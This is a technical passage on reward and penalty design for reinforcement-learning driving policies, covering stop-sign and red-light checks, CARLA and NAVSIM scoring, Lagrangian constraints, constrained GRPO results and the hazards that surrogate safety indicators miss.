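*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses a stop-sign rule that depends only on the car's current position and speed. The software checks 25 driving rules at every time step and records a stop-sign violation whenever the car is within 5 metres of a stop sign and moving faster than 0.5 metres per second. Hajieghrary and colleagues use the rule to evaluate driving, not to train a policy. But the rule is short and easy to copy, so it is worth working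 out how it would affect training as a penalty of 1 per step, at ten steps a second.

A car that brakes steadily at 3 metres per second squared to stop at the line is travelling at 5.5 metres per second when it is 5 metres away. It takes another 1.66 seconds to slow to 0.5 metres per second, so it receives about 17 penalties. A car that runs the sign at 10 metres per second covers the same 5 metres in half a second and receives 5 penalties.

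The difference grows if the code keeps measuring distance after the car has passed the sign. A car that pulls away at 2 metres per second squared takes 2.2 seconds to cover the next 5 metres and collects about 20 more penalties. The car that ran the sign collects another 5, which brings the totals to 37 for the lawful driver and 10 for the violator.

A policy could reduce this penalty in ways the designer did not want, by crossing faster, creeping past at 0.4 metres per second, or stopping at the sign and never leaving.

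Hajieghrary and colleagues average the violations over all the time steps in a scenario instead of adding them up. Their scenarios last about 187 steps, so if only the steps before the line are counted, the lawful stop in the example would score 90.9% and the car that ran the sign 97.3%. Averaging makes the penalties smaller, but the car that ran the sign still scores better than the one that stopped.

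The paper's averages hide the problem because few time steps involve a stop sign. The recorded human drivers scored 99.07% and the paper's controller scored 98.79%, although the controller has no stop-sign rule. Hajieghrary and colleagues caution that a high score on a rule that rarely applies is weak evidence of a controller's ability. A score of 99.07% corresponds to about 1.7 violations per scenario, which one ordinary stop in every ten scenarios would be enough to produce.

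A better penalty for the approach compares the car's speed with the highest speed from which it could still stop comfortably:

$$v_{\text{allowed}} = \sqrt{2bd}$$

Here *d* is the distance to the line and *b* is a comfortable braking rate. With *b* at 3 metres per second squared, the lawful car stays at the limit and receives no penalty. The car that runs the sign at 10 metres per second exceeds the limit from 16.7 metres away and receives about 17 penalties. These start well before the violation, while braking still helps. This version still needs the state machine to switch the term off once the car has stopped, because a car pulling away also exceeds the limit just before the line.

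Hajieghrary and colleagues' controller uses another graded term for red lights. It multiplies the car's speed above 0.5 metres per second by a weight that rises from 0 at 30 metres to 1 at the stopping point. The weight must stay at zero beyond 30 metres. Otherwise it would become negative and reward the controller for accelerating towards a distant red light.

### CARLA's stop test and the penalties built on it

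CARLA has separate tests for the two most common must-stop rules, listed in *OpenSCENARIO Support* as RunningStopTest and RunningRedLightTest. The public code for the stop test records which sign applies to the car and whether the car has slowed below 0.1 metres per second since coming under that sign. If the car leaves the sign's area without slowing below that speed, the test counts one violation. It then clears these records.

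The area where a stop sign applies comes from the map. The code in CARLA's *StopSignComponent 8cpp source* reads which lanes a sign governs and creates a stop box for each. This prevents a sign on a side road from applying to traffic on the main road, but if the map lacks the sign, the test can't check whether a vehicle stopped for it.

Roach uses the stop test from the CARLA Leaderboard, the simulator's public benchmark, as part of its training signal. Running a stop sign ends the episode with a penalty of 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty is therefore 3.5 for rolling through at 2.5 metres per second and 11 for driving through at 10, so the policy benefits from slowing down even before it has learned to stop.

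Roach is also rewarded for matching a desired speed, and that speed falls towards zero as the car approaches a hazard such as a red light. When Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy on this reward, it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. The policy received the full speed reward while stopped at a red light, and lights in CARLA are red for much longer than they are green, so it could get more reward by waiting for the next red. A penalty for crossing without stopping doesn't create this incentive, because the policy gets no reward for standing still.

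Jaeger and colleagues designed a reward that ends the episode if the car crosses a stop sign without first slowing to 0 metres per second. It subtracts an extra 1 point for running a red light, but nothing extra for a stop sign. A policy that runs a stop sign therefore loses only what it would have earned on the rest of the route. The whole route is worth 100 points, so before discounting, the policy loses up to 50 points for a violation halfway along and at most 1 point when 1% of the route remains.

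The benchmark also penalises running a stop sign less than running a red light. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, one red-light violation multiplies the score for a route by 0.71, and one stop-sign violation multiplies it by 0.8.

The next table compares the signals from three ways of passing a stop sign. The lawful driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and the other two hold a steady speed. The rulebook row assumes a penalty of 1 per step and counts only the steps before the line.

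| Penalty | Full stop | Roll through at 2.5 m/s | Drive through at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook rule, added up per step | 17 | 20 | 5 |
| CARLA's stop test, 1 per violation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Roach | 0 | 3.5 and episode ends | 11 and episode ends |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 0 | episode ends | episode ends |

### A graded reward for stopping in the right place

An earlier design has no state machine and instead rewards the car for being at the right place at the right speed. Huang, Braghin and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Drive via Apprenticeship Learning and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car to drive along a straight road and stop at a sign, with no other traffic. Their stop-sign term is

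$$\varphi_1 = \exp\left(-\frac{(v - v^*)^2 + (d - d^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

where *v* is the car's speed, *d* is its distance from the sign, *v*\* and *d*\* are the ideal values, and σ sets how quickly the term changes. The term is 0 when the car stands exactly where it should and approaches −1 as speed or distance moves away from the ideal. With an illustrative σ of 2, a car that is 2 metres per second too fast and 2 metres too far away receives −0.63.

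The weight on the stop-sign term comes from human driving. A person drove 150 runs in a simulator, 30 of them deliberately badly, because perfect driving would have produced no penalties to learn from. An algorithm then searched for the weights that best explained the driver's behaviour. It gave the stop-sign term a weight of 0.55, comfort 0.29 and the speed limit 0.16.

This reward gives the policy useful guidance close to the sign, where small improvements in speed or position raise the reward. Further away, the term is almost flat at −1. The larger problem is that the best policy under this term is to stay at the sign forever. A stationary car in the ideal position receives 0 from the term at every step, while a car that drives on will soon receive about −0.55 after weighting. That suits an exercise that ends with the stop, but on a longer route the code would have to switch the term off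 after the stop, which again requires memory.

### Treating stop lines as yield lines

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, chose not to penalise the car at stop lines. They trained policies by self-play, in which copies of the same policy drive all the moving vehicles in a simulation. Their map of Tartu, Estonia, stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Because yield signs are much more common there, they treated every such line as a yield line, where a car should stop only if it has to let someone pass.

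When they tested the policies in CARLA, stop-sign violations were common. They watched recordings of 117 of them:

- In 62%, the junction was empty or the car had no need to interact with the other vehicles there.
- In 24%, the car stopped to let another vehicle pass, but before or after the sign.
- In 14%, the car didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

A stop-sign penalty would apply to all 117, but a penalty for failing to yield would apply only to the 14%, or about 16. Which is better depends on whether the designer wants the policy to prevent crashes or to obey the law. All of the stop-sign penalties would be for illegal driving, but most of that driving is harmless.

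The policies didn't learn the yield rule either. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts between a car on the main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the test, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other without using the line to decide who goes first. This works when all the cars run the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

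A penalty for failing to yield would be hard to write because it depends on whether another vehicle had priority, whether the two would have met, and whether that vehicle had to slow down. Sisask and colleagues report that they haven't found a general algorithm for this and suggest learning it from human driving. A must-stop check is much easier to write, which is one reason to use it even where stopping isn't always necessary for safety.

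Adding the check to their training might not have been enough. They trained two kinds of network and used one of them, a Transformer, for the junction tests. It takes input only from the current moment, and its listed inputs don't include whether the car has already stopped, so the designers would have had to add that input too.

### Red lights and crossings

The state machine used for stop signs can also cover other places where a car must stop, but the stop line and the release condition change.

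| Place | When the car must stop | What releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | always | a full stop |
| Red light | while the light is red | green |
| Pedestrian crossing | when someone is crossing or, in some places, waiting to cross | a clear crossing |
| School bus, in the US | while the bus shows its stop signals | the bus turning its signals off |

**Red-light checks** need less memory than stop-sign checks, because the colour of the light usually shows whether the car may cross. An exception is a turn on red, which many US junctions permit after a full stop.

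Deciding what counts as crossing is harder. Sisask and colleagues penalised a car whose outline touched a red stop line. CARLA also counts a violation if a car has passed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and estimated that about 84% came from this difference between the two rules.

In the other 16%, the stop lines used in training covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and passing beside the line. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red, whichever lane the car uses.

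A red-light check can also penalise a car that had no way to comply. In one simulation, each colour lasts between 0.5 and 10 seconds, and the strongest braking is 4 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 10 metres per second therefore needs 12.5 metres to stop. If the light turns yellow when the car is 12 metres away and red half a second later, the car crosses on red whether it brakes or not. The check could avoid this by exempting cars that were too close to stop when the light turned yellow.

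**Pedestrian crossings** may require a car to stop or only to yield. Hajieghrary and colleagues record a violation when a pedestrian is on a nearby crossing and the car is moving faster than 2 metres per second. Sisask and colleagues ran 64 tests with a pedestrian walking across. The car stopped in 14%, drove through in front of the pedestrian in 15% and passed behind in 71%. A check that required a stop would penalise passing in front and passing behind, although passing in front is plainly worse. In tests where the pedestrian stood waiting, the car stopped in 39%. A check that covers only people already on the crossing would have missed the 61% where it did not stop.

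### Two recalls that show what the rule must cover

Two US recalls of automated driving software show how an incomplete must-stop rule can affect driving on real roads. The recalls concern how the cars drove and are not evidence about how either company trained its software.

In January 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars with a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. Tesla reported to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that a "rolling stop" feature let the cars pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour (2.5 metres per second). The feature worked only if several conditions were met, one being that the car had detected no relevant vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla switched it off with a software update.

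On an empty road, the feature treated a stop sign much like a yield sign. A TTC check would not flag this, and neither would an indicator that fires only when another road user is close. A must-stop check would flag it every time, provided that it counted a car as stopped only at speeds well below 2.5 metres per second.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 of its driverless taxis because they could drive past stopped school buses that had their signals on. NHTSA had opened an investigation that October after a report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had stopped beside a school bus, then driven around the front of it while the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. Waymo updated the software in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations afterward. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation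 in January 2026.

The Atlanta car would have passed a stop-sign check, because it did stop. A school-bus check must keep the car in the "stopped" state until the bus turns off its signals. It must also place the stop line relative to the bus instead of taking it from a map, since a bus can stop almost anywhere. On many undivided roads oncoming traffic has to stop too, so a check that looks only at the lead vehicle in the car's own lane would miss a bus stopped in the oncoming lane.

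## Combining the indicators with the rest of the reward

The checks for time-to-collision (TTC), time headway, blind spots and required stops each produce a separate number, but most learning algorithms need one reward per step. The designer has to decide how much a violation counts against progress, comfort and the other checks. The four main options are to add the terms, multiply them, end the episode at a violation, or limit how often violations may happen.

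### Weighted sums

The most common method adds the terms with a weight on each:

$$r = \sum_j w_j r_j - \sum_k p_k I_k$$

Here the *r_j* are rewards such as progress, the *I_k* are the indicator outputs, and the designer chooses the weights *w_j* and *p_k*.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, for example, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by self-play and then taught a camera-based policy to imitate it. The table shows the main reward terms with the weights for a careful driver.

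| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1, once |
| Driving along the lane faster than 2.5 m/s | +0.0025 per second |
| Collision | −3, minus 0.1 for each m/s of speed |
| Leaving the road | −3 |
| Running a red light | −1 |
| Harsh acceleration, braking or cornering | −0.05 per step for each limit exceeded |

An episode lasts up to 20 seconds, so steady driving earns at most 0.05 and nearly all the positive reward comes from reaching the goal. Running one red light cancels the goal reward. The reward has no term for TTC, headway, blind spots or stop signs.

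During training, Rowe and colleagues draw most of these weights at random for each car and give them to the policy as an input, so a single policy learns a range of driving styles. The designers still have to choose weights that produce careful driving, but they can do so after training, when they can see the results.

### How large a penalty has to be

In a weighted sum, a policy can gain by breaking a rule if the violation earns more than it costs. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre and drives at 10 metres per second, and a full stop at a stop sign costs it 4 seconds. In that time it would have covered 40 metres. Ignoring discounting, running the sign pays unless the penalty exceeds 40. In general, the penalty must satisfy

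$$p > \frac{w\, v\, T}{q}$$

where *w* is the reward per metre, *v* the speed, *T* the time that obeying the rule costs, and *q* the share of violations that the check detects. If the check misses half of them, the penalty has to exceed 80.

Discounting lowers the figure a little. At ten steps a second with a discount factor of 0.99, the car loses about 33 points over 40 steps without reward, instead of 40. The way an episode ends matters more. The calculation assumes a fixed driving time, so a car that stops covers less distance. If the episode instead ends at the destination and has no time limit, the car earns the same total for the route whether or not it stops, and without discounting any penalty above zero is enough to make stopping the better choice.

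A penalty that is too small can also make the worst violation score highest. In the earlier stop-sign example, a full stop delayed the car by 4.2 seconds and rolling through delayed it by 2.3. Without a penalty, rolling through scores 19 points more than stopping, and driving through at full speed scores 42 more. With a yes/no penalty of 30, rolling through scores 11 points less than stopping, but driving through at full speed still scores 12 more. A penalty that grows with speed, like Roach's, reduces this problem.

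### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues applied the same kind of arithmetic to rewards published from 2017 to 2020. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would choose to stay parked, so a sound reward should give that option the higher total.

They could calculate both totals for nine reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher total. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which they say real-world safety standards don't fit.

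If the collision penalty is too small, a car that crashes can score higher than one that stays parked. The reward that CARLA's developers published with the simulator in 2017 gives 1 point per metre. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway earns 500 points for distance and 3 for gaining speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane. Total damage to the car subtracts only 0.00002, so it finishes with about 501. A parked car gets 0. The collision penalty would have had to exceed 501 for the crashed car to score lower than the parked one.

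For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues asked how often the car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. They looked for the success rate *p* at which

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\, G_{\text{success}} + (1 - p)\, G_{\text{crash}}$$

where *G* is the undiscounted total for a trip. One of the two rewards, for crossing intersections, subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 per step, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. The totals are −1 for staying parked, 0.8 for success and −10.1 for a crash, which gives *p* = 0.83. Under this reward, driving beats waiting even if the car crashes on one trip in six.

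The stricter of the two rewards had a break-even point of about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers. These figures depend on assumptions about route length and speed, but different assumptions would not close such a large gap.

A very large collision penalty can make standing still the best choice for an untrained policy. Suppose a route is worth 1,000 points and the policy crashes halfway on one trip in ten. Its average total is 950 minus a tenth of the penalty, so standing still, which scores zero, is better if the penalty exceeds 9,500. Once the policy crashes on only one trip in a thousand, the penalty can be nearly a million before standing still is better. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

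Few designers seem to have made such calculations. Knox and colleagues heard from eight research teams about how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained policy looked satisfactory. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm, training time and traffic the team used.

### Charging per step or per event

The effect of a penalty depends on how often the program applies it, as well as on its weight. CIRL, a 2018 driving method in Knox and colleagues' review, subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle and 100 for overlapping the oncoming lane. The collision penalty applies once, but the lane penalty applies at every 0.1-second step, so one second in the oncoming lane subtracts 1,000 points, ten times the collision penalty. However, a collision also ends the episode and forfeits the reward from the rest of the trip.

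By contrast, CARLA's 2017 reward penalises the *change* in how much of the car overlaps the oncoming lane. A car loses 2 points when it moves fully into that lane and regains them when it moves back. Before discounting, the total penalty is therefore zero if the car returns, however long it drove on the wrong side of the road.

The total from a per-step penalty also depends on the simulator's step length. Rowe and colleagues remove this effect from several of their terms by multiplying them by the step length, but they don't do this for harsh driving. At their training step of 0.3 seconds, one second of hard braking incurs about three penalties for exceeding the acceleration limit, whereas at 0.1 seconds it would incur ten.

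The type of violation suggests which method to use. Following too closely lasts over time, so the penalty at each step should be multiplied by the step length to make the total proportional to the violation's duration. Crossing a stop line without stopping is a single event, so it should be penalized once.

### When TTC and headway fire together

Two indicators can penalise the same hazard twice. For example, if the TTC and headway checks both have a threshold of 2 seconds, every TTC violation is also a headway violation. If each check has a weight of 1, a TTC violation then incurs a total penalty of 2, while moving into an occupied lane incurs only 1.

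Knox and colleagues call overlapping reward attributes redundant. They recommend either removing the overlap from all but one term or moving it into a term of its own. For TTC and headway, the simplest way to remove the overlap is to subtract only the larger of the two penalties. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 metres per second, 10 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second. TTC is 2 seconds and headway is 0.5 seconds. With linear penalties and thresholds of 4 seconds for TTC and 2 seconds for headway, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.75. Subtracting only the larger takes 0.75 from the reward instead of 1.25.

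However, taking the larger value can remove the policy's immediate benefit from matching the lead vehicle's speed. If the lead vehicle were also travelling at 20 metres per second, the TTC penalty would be zero, but the larger of the two penalties would still be 0.75. The double penalty is a mistake only if it is unintended, because keeping both terms preserves that benefit as long as the designer sets their weights by looking at the combined penalty.

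### Products: PDMS and EPDMS

Multiplying the terms prevents a policy from making up for a serious violation with progress. NAVSIM's original score, PDMS, works this way. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-WAM*, list its five parts, which combine as

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{w_1\,\mathrm{EP} + w_2\,\mathrm{TTC} + w_3\,\mathrm{C}}{w_1 + w_2 + w_3}$$

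NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying within the drivable area, EP for the ego vehicle's progress and C for comfort. An at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area multiplies the other terms by zero.

The second version of NAVSIM uses an extended score, EPDMS. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give its weights:

$$\mathrm{EPDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \mathrm{DDC} \times \mathrm{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{HC} + 2\,\mathrm{EC} + 2\,\mathrm{LK}}{16}$$

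DDC is driving in the correct direction and TLC is obeying traffic lights. HC and EC are two measures of comfort, and LK is lane keeping. A violation does not lower the score if the human driver in the recording committed the same one.

TTC is inside the fraction, so a plan that fails the TTC check still gets most of the score. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and passes everything else scores 0.94. Failing the TTC check reduces that to 0.63, while leaving the road reduces it to 0. A policy trained on this score can trade TTC against progress, but the two have equal weights, so a plan that fails the TTC check would have to gain 100 percentage points of progress to break even.

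A score of 0 gives the policy little guidance when it is driving badly. A plan that clips the kerb scores 0, the same as a plan that leaves the road and hits another car, so the policy gets no reward for improving from the worse plan to the better one.

A softer product uses factors between 0 and 1, like the 0.8 that CARLA's Leaderboard applies for each stop-sign violation. The penalty then grows with the reward being multiplied. On a route worth 1,000 points, the first violation removes 200 points and the second removes 160, because the second factor applies to the remaining 800. On a route worth 100 points, the first violation removes only 20.

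### Ending the episode

If an episode ends at a violation, the policy loses all the reward it could still have earned. The advantage of the final step becomes

$$A_t = r_t - V(s_t)$$

because there is no next state to add value. For the car in the first worked example, which earned 0.5 per step and had a value of 50, running a stop sign would give an advantage of 0.5 − 50 = −49.5. The designer has not chosen this number. It is small early in training, when the policy earns little, and grows as the policy improves.

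Ending the episode penalizes a policy only if the expected reward from the rest of the trip is positive, and benefits it if that reward is negative. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle, which may do better by crashing than by waiting because the penalties for lack of progress add up. A reward function that Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka published in 2019, one of those Knox and colleagues examined, has this flaw. It subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision that ends the episode, so waiting more than ten seconds brings a larger total penalty, before discounting, than crashing immediately.

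Rowe and colleagues use a variation. When a car collides, leaves the road or runs a red light, the simulator stops it where it is but keeps the episode going. The car can no longer reach its goal, and the other cars have to drive around it, which gives them practice with unexpected obstacles.

Ending the episode suits clear, infrequent events such as collisions and red-light violations. Low TTC and short headway are too common in ordinary traffic for this, because many episodes would end before the policy had learned anything about the rest of the route.

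### A limit on violations

In constrained training, the designer sets a limit *d_k* on each cost and the training method finds the penalty weights. The usual method, named after Lagrange, combines reward and costs into one expression:

$$\mathcal{L} = J_R - \sum_k \lambda_k \left(J_{C_k} - d_k\right)$$

*J_R* is the policy's expected reward and *J*_{C_k} its expected cost. The multiplier λ_k acts as the penalty weight. Training alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy with the current multipliers, then adjusts each multiplier:

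$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k} - d_k)\right)$$

where η sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose the limit is 1% and η is 10. If 5% of trips contain a violation, the multiplier rises by 0.4. If only 0.5% do, it falls by 0.05.

In the stop-sign example, the multiplier would keep rising until it passed 40 and stopping gave more reward than running the sign. If the policy then stopped at every sign, the multiplier would start to fall, so it may move back and forth around 40 instead of settling.

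Yes/no indicators make the limit easy to state. If an indicator returns 1 for a trip with a violation and 0 for a trip without one, its average is the share of trips with a violation, so a limit of 0.01 allows a violation on at most one trip in a hundred. With a graded cost, an average of 0.05 could mean a trivial violation on every trip or the worst possible violation on one trip in twenty. However, a yes/no indicator counts a near miss and a slight infringement equally.

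Girgis and colleagues add a rule that keeps the weights on the reward and all the costs summing to 1:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_R} + \sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Training adjusts the *z* values instead of the multipliers. With three constraints and every *z* at 0, the reward and each constraint have a weight of 0.25. If one constraint's *z* rises to 3, its weight becomes 0.87 and the other three weights fall to 0.04 each. A badly violated constraint can therefore dominate training for a while without making the updates very large.

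Choosing the limits is still difficult. Girgis and colleagues warn that if the policy cannot meet one of them, progress on the others may stall, because under their weighting rule the multiplier for that limit would keep growing and reduce the weight on everything else.

### Indicators that never change within a group

Girgis and colleagues built their method on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without a critic. As in WAM-Diff's training on NAVSIM scores, the program compares each plan's reward with the average for a group of plans from the same scene:

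$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

As with NAVSIM's TTC check, any indicator that has the same value for every plan in the group has no effect on this comparison. If all 16 plans run a red light and each loses 1 point, the average also falls by 1, so each plan's difference from the average stays the same. The indicator also has no effect if none of the plans runs the light.

Rules that are rarely broken therefore provide very little guidance. If each plan independently has a 1% chance of a violation, 85% of groups of 16 plans contain none. Traffic-light compliance ranged from 99.6% to 99.8% in Wang and colleagues' comparison of 11 planners on the second version of NAVSIM. At those rates, 94 to 97% of groups would contain no violation. The true share is probably higher, because violations tend to cluster in difficult scenes. Girgis and colleagues left the traffic-light rule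 out of their constraints because their policy almost always obeyed it.

The opposite case, where every plan in a difficult scene leaves the road, is more worrying. The indicator is again constant, so the policy gets no guidance where it most needs to improve. With a constraint, the multiplier still rises because it depends on the average violation rate, but this doesn't help in that scene because the indicator is the same for every plan.

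A critic doesn't solve this problem. If an indicator subtracts 1 at every step whatever the car does, a critic with a discount factor of 0.99 learns to predict a value 100 points lower, so the advantage changes by −1 − 99 + 100 = 0. The penalty does affect the advantage if the policy can end the episode early, because doing so avoids further penalties.

### Why adding first distorts the weights

With several terms, a GRPO program can add them up and then normalise the total, or normalise each term and then add. Girgis and colleagues show that the order matters. If the program adds first, the weight that each normalised term actually receives is

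$$\tilde{\lambda}_k = \lambda_k \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}$$

where σ_k is the standard deviation of that term within the group and σ_S is the standard deviation of the total. A term that varies a lot gets more weight than the designer intended.

Suppose the reward and one yes/no indicator both have a weight of 0.5, and the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 within the group of 16 plans. If 8 plans break the rule, the indicator's standard deviation is 0.5, so its effective weight is five times the reward's. If only one plan breaks the rule, the indicator's standard deviation is 0.24 and its effective weight is 2.4 times the reward's. The effective weights are therefore unequal and vary with the number of plans that break the rule.

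This is particularly awkward for a constraint, because raising one multiplier changes σ_S and with it the weight of every other term. Girgis and colleagues instead normalise each term first:

$$A_i = \lambda_R Z_{R,i} - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_{C_k,i}$$

where *Z* is a term minus its group average, divided by its own standard deviation. Each multiplier then has the weight it is supposed to have.

Normalising first also gives rarer violations a stronger correction. If only one plan in 16 breaks the rule, its *Z* is 3.9, compared with 1 for each violating plan if eight do. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method no longer optimises the original Lagrangian exactly.

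The first comparison of the two methods used a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. Adding before normalising made the agent avoid lava almost completely, even with a lava weight of only 0.01. When normalisation came first, raising the weight reduced contact with lava gradually, and the agent reached the goal more often.

### Constrained GRPO on NAVSIM

For their driving experiment, Girgis and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input. They trained it to imitate human driving, first on 83 hours of driving in Japan and then on 92,000 NAVSIM scenes. They then used about 11,000 further scenes for reinforcement learning, with 16 plans per group.

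The main reward was the weighted average inside EPDMS, which covers progress, TTC, comfort and lane keeping. The three constraints were avoiding at-fault collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the correct direction, each with a violation rate limit of 1%.

TTC was part of the reward, not a constraint. When the multiplier for the drivable area rose, the weights on TTC and progress both fell. The results table has no column for TTC, so the experiment doesn't show whether constrained training made the policy keep a safer TTC.

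The policies were tested on Navhard, a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes. Stage 1 uses 450 real scenes. Stage 2 uses 5,462 synthetic scenes in which the car starts from a poor position or heading and has to correct it. The table lists EPDMS for both stages, and the drivable-area and progress scores for stage 1. PPO is a widely used training method with a critic, and PPO-Lagrangian adds the same three constraints to it.

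| Training | EPDMS, stage 1 | EPDMS, stage 2 | Drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| GRPO, equal weights, adding first | 0.445 | 0.347 | 0.625 | 0.968 |
| GRPO, equal weights, normalising first | 0.490 | 0.370 | 0.661 | 0.954 |
| GRPO, tuned weights, normalising first | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| GRPO, EPDMS as reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
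| PPO, EPDMS as reward | 0.589 | 0.415 | 0.731 | 0.862 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.891 | 0.721 |
| Constrained GRPO, adding first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.796 |

Without constraints, reinforcement learning made the policy worse than imitation alone in both stages. With equal weights, the policy made more progress but left the road much more often. The tuned weights put 80% of the total weight on the drivable area, where the imitation policy was weakest, but the resulting policy still scored lower than the imitation policy.

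Using EPDMS as the reward also failed to improve EPDMS. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the way EPDMS multiplies its terms, which removes the learning signal whenever a plan breaks one of the main rules. If every plan in a group breaks a rule, they all score 0 and the policy learns nothing from that scene. When no plan in a group breaks a rule, the plans probably differ mostly in progress, which would explain why progress rose from 0.836 to 0.944.

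This result doesn't rule out multiplicative rewards in general. Jaeger and colleagues successfully trained a policy on a reward that multiplies progress by penalty factors, but they used 300 million samples and softer factors for minor violations. Girgis and colleagues made only two passes through 11,000 scenes.

Constrained GRPO had the best stage 1 score of the trained policies when it normalised first, but PPO-Lagrangian scored higher in stage 2 (0.536 against 0.516). PPO-Lagrangian also had fewer at-fault collisions in both stages, though it drove more cautiously, made the least progress of any policy in the table, and needed a second 3-billion-parameter network as a critic. The constraints therefore seem to account for more of the improvement than the choice of GRPO does. The table gives no range across repeated runs, so the small differences between the constrained methods are uncertain.

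Within GRPO, the order of adding and normalising the terms mattered. When the program added the terms before normalising, the multiplier for the drivable-area constraint rose almost to its maximum during training, but compliance stayed below the 99% target while progress kept increasing. When it normalised the terms before adding them, compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps. At around 2,500 steps, the policy was meeting the drivable-area target but colliding more often, and the weight shifted to the collision constraint.

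The best version stayed in the drivable area in only 92.8% of stage 1 scenes and 83.0% of stage 2 scenes, below the 99% target. The limit applies to the scenes used in training, and a policy that stays within it there can still exceed it on harder scenes. PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules and access to the simulator's own data, scored 0.834 in stage 1 and 0.687 in stage 2, higher than any of the trained policies.

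## Which hazards the indicators miss and which safe driving they penalise

A hazard that no indicator detects brings no penalty until the car crashes, however well the designer sets the weights and limits. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues warn that surrogate measures give only a partial picture of safety because they cover a predetermined set of situations that can lead to a crash between two vehicles. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, similarly object that some existing methods work only in the scenarios they were designed for.

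### Nine hazards against four indicators

The table assumes correct code, complete data and these settings:

- The time-to-collision (TTC) check projects the outlines of all road users forward at constant velocity and fires below 2 seconds.
- The headway check fires when the nearest vehicle ahead in the ego vehicle's lane is less than 2 seconds away.
- The blind-spot check fires when the ego vehicle touches a lane line while another vehicle is alongside or closing from behind in the next lane.
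- The must-stop check fires when the ego vehicle crosses a stop line on red, or passes a stop sign without having stopped.

"Late" means that when the indicator fires, braking at 6 metres per second squared may no longer prevent a crash.

| Hazard | TTC | Headway | Blind-spot | Must-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle brakes | Late at short gaps, because the closing speed starts at zero | Fires beforehand if the car follows closely | Never: no lane change | Never: no stop line |
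| Another car cuts in | Late, or never if it is as fast as the ego vehicle | Fires once the other car is in the lane | Never: the ego vehicle stays in its lane | Never: no stop line |
| Crossing traffic | Fires if both cars hold their speed | Never: the other car is not in the lane | Never: no lane change | Fires only if the ego vehicle broke the rule |
| Oncoming vehicle | Late: the gap closes too fast | Late: ignores the other car's speed | Never: looks beside and behind | Never: no stop line |
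| Pedestrian steps out | Late: predicts nothing while the pedestrian stands still | Never: covers vehicles only | Never: covers vehicles only | Never: no stop line |
| Person hidden behind a parked van | Late, and for something the policy cannot see | Never: covers vehicles only | Never: covers vehicles only | Never: no stop line |
| Debris | Never: covers road users only | Never: covers vehicles only | Never: covers vehicles only | Never: no stop line |
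| Red light | Fires only if someone is crossing | Never: no vehicle ahead | Never: no lane change | Fires at the line |
| Ego vehicle drifts sideways | Fires 2 seconds before contact with a car alongside | Never: looks ahead only | Fires at the lane line if a vehicle is near | Never: no stop line |

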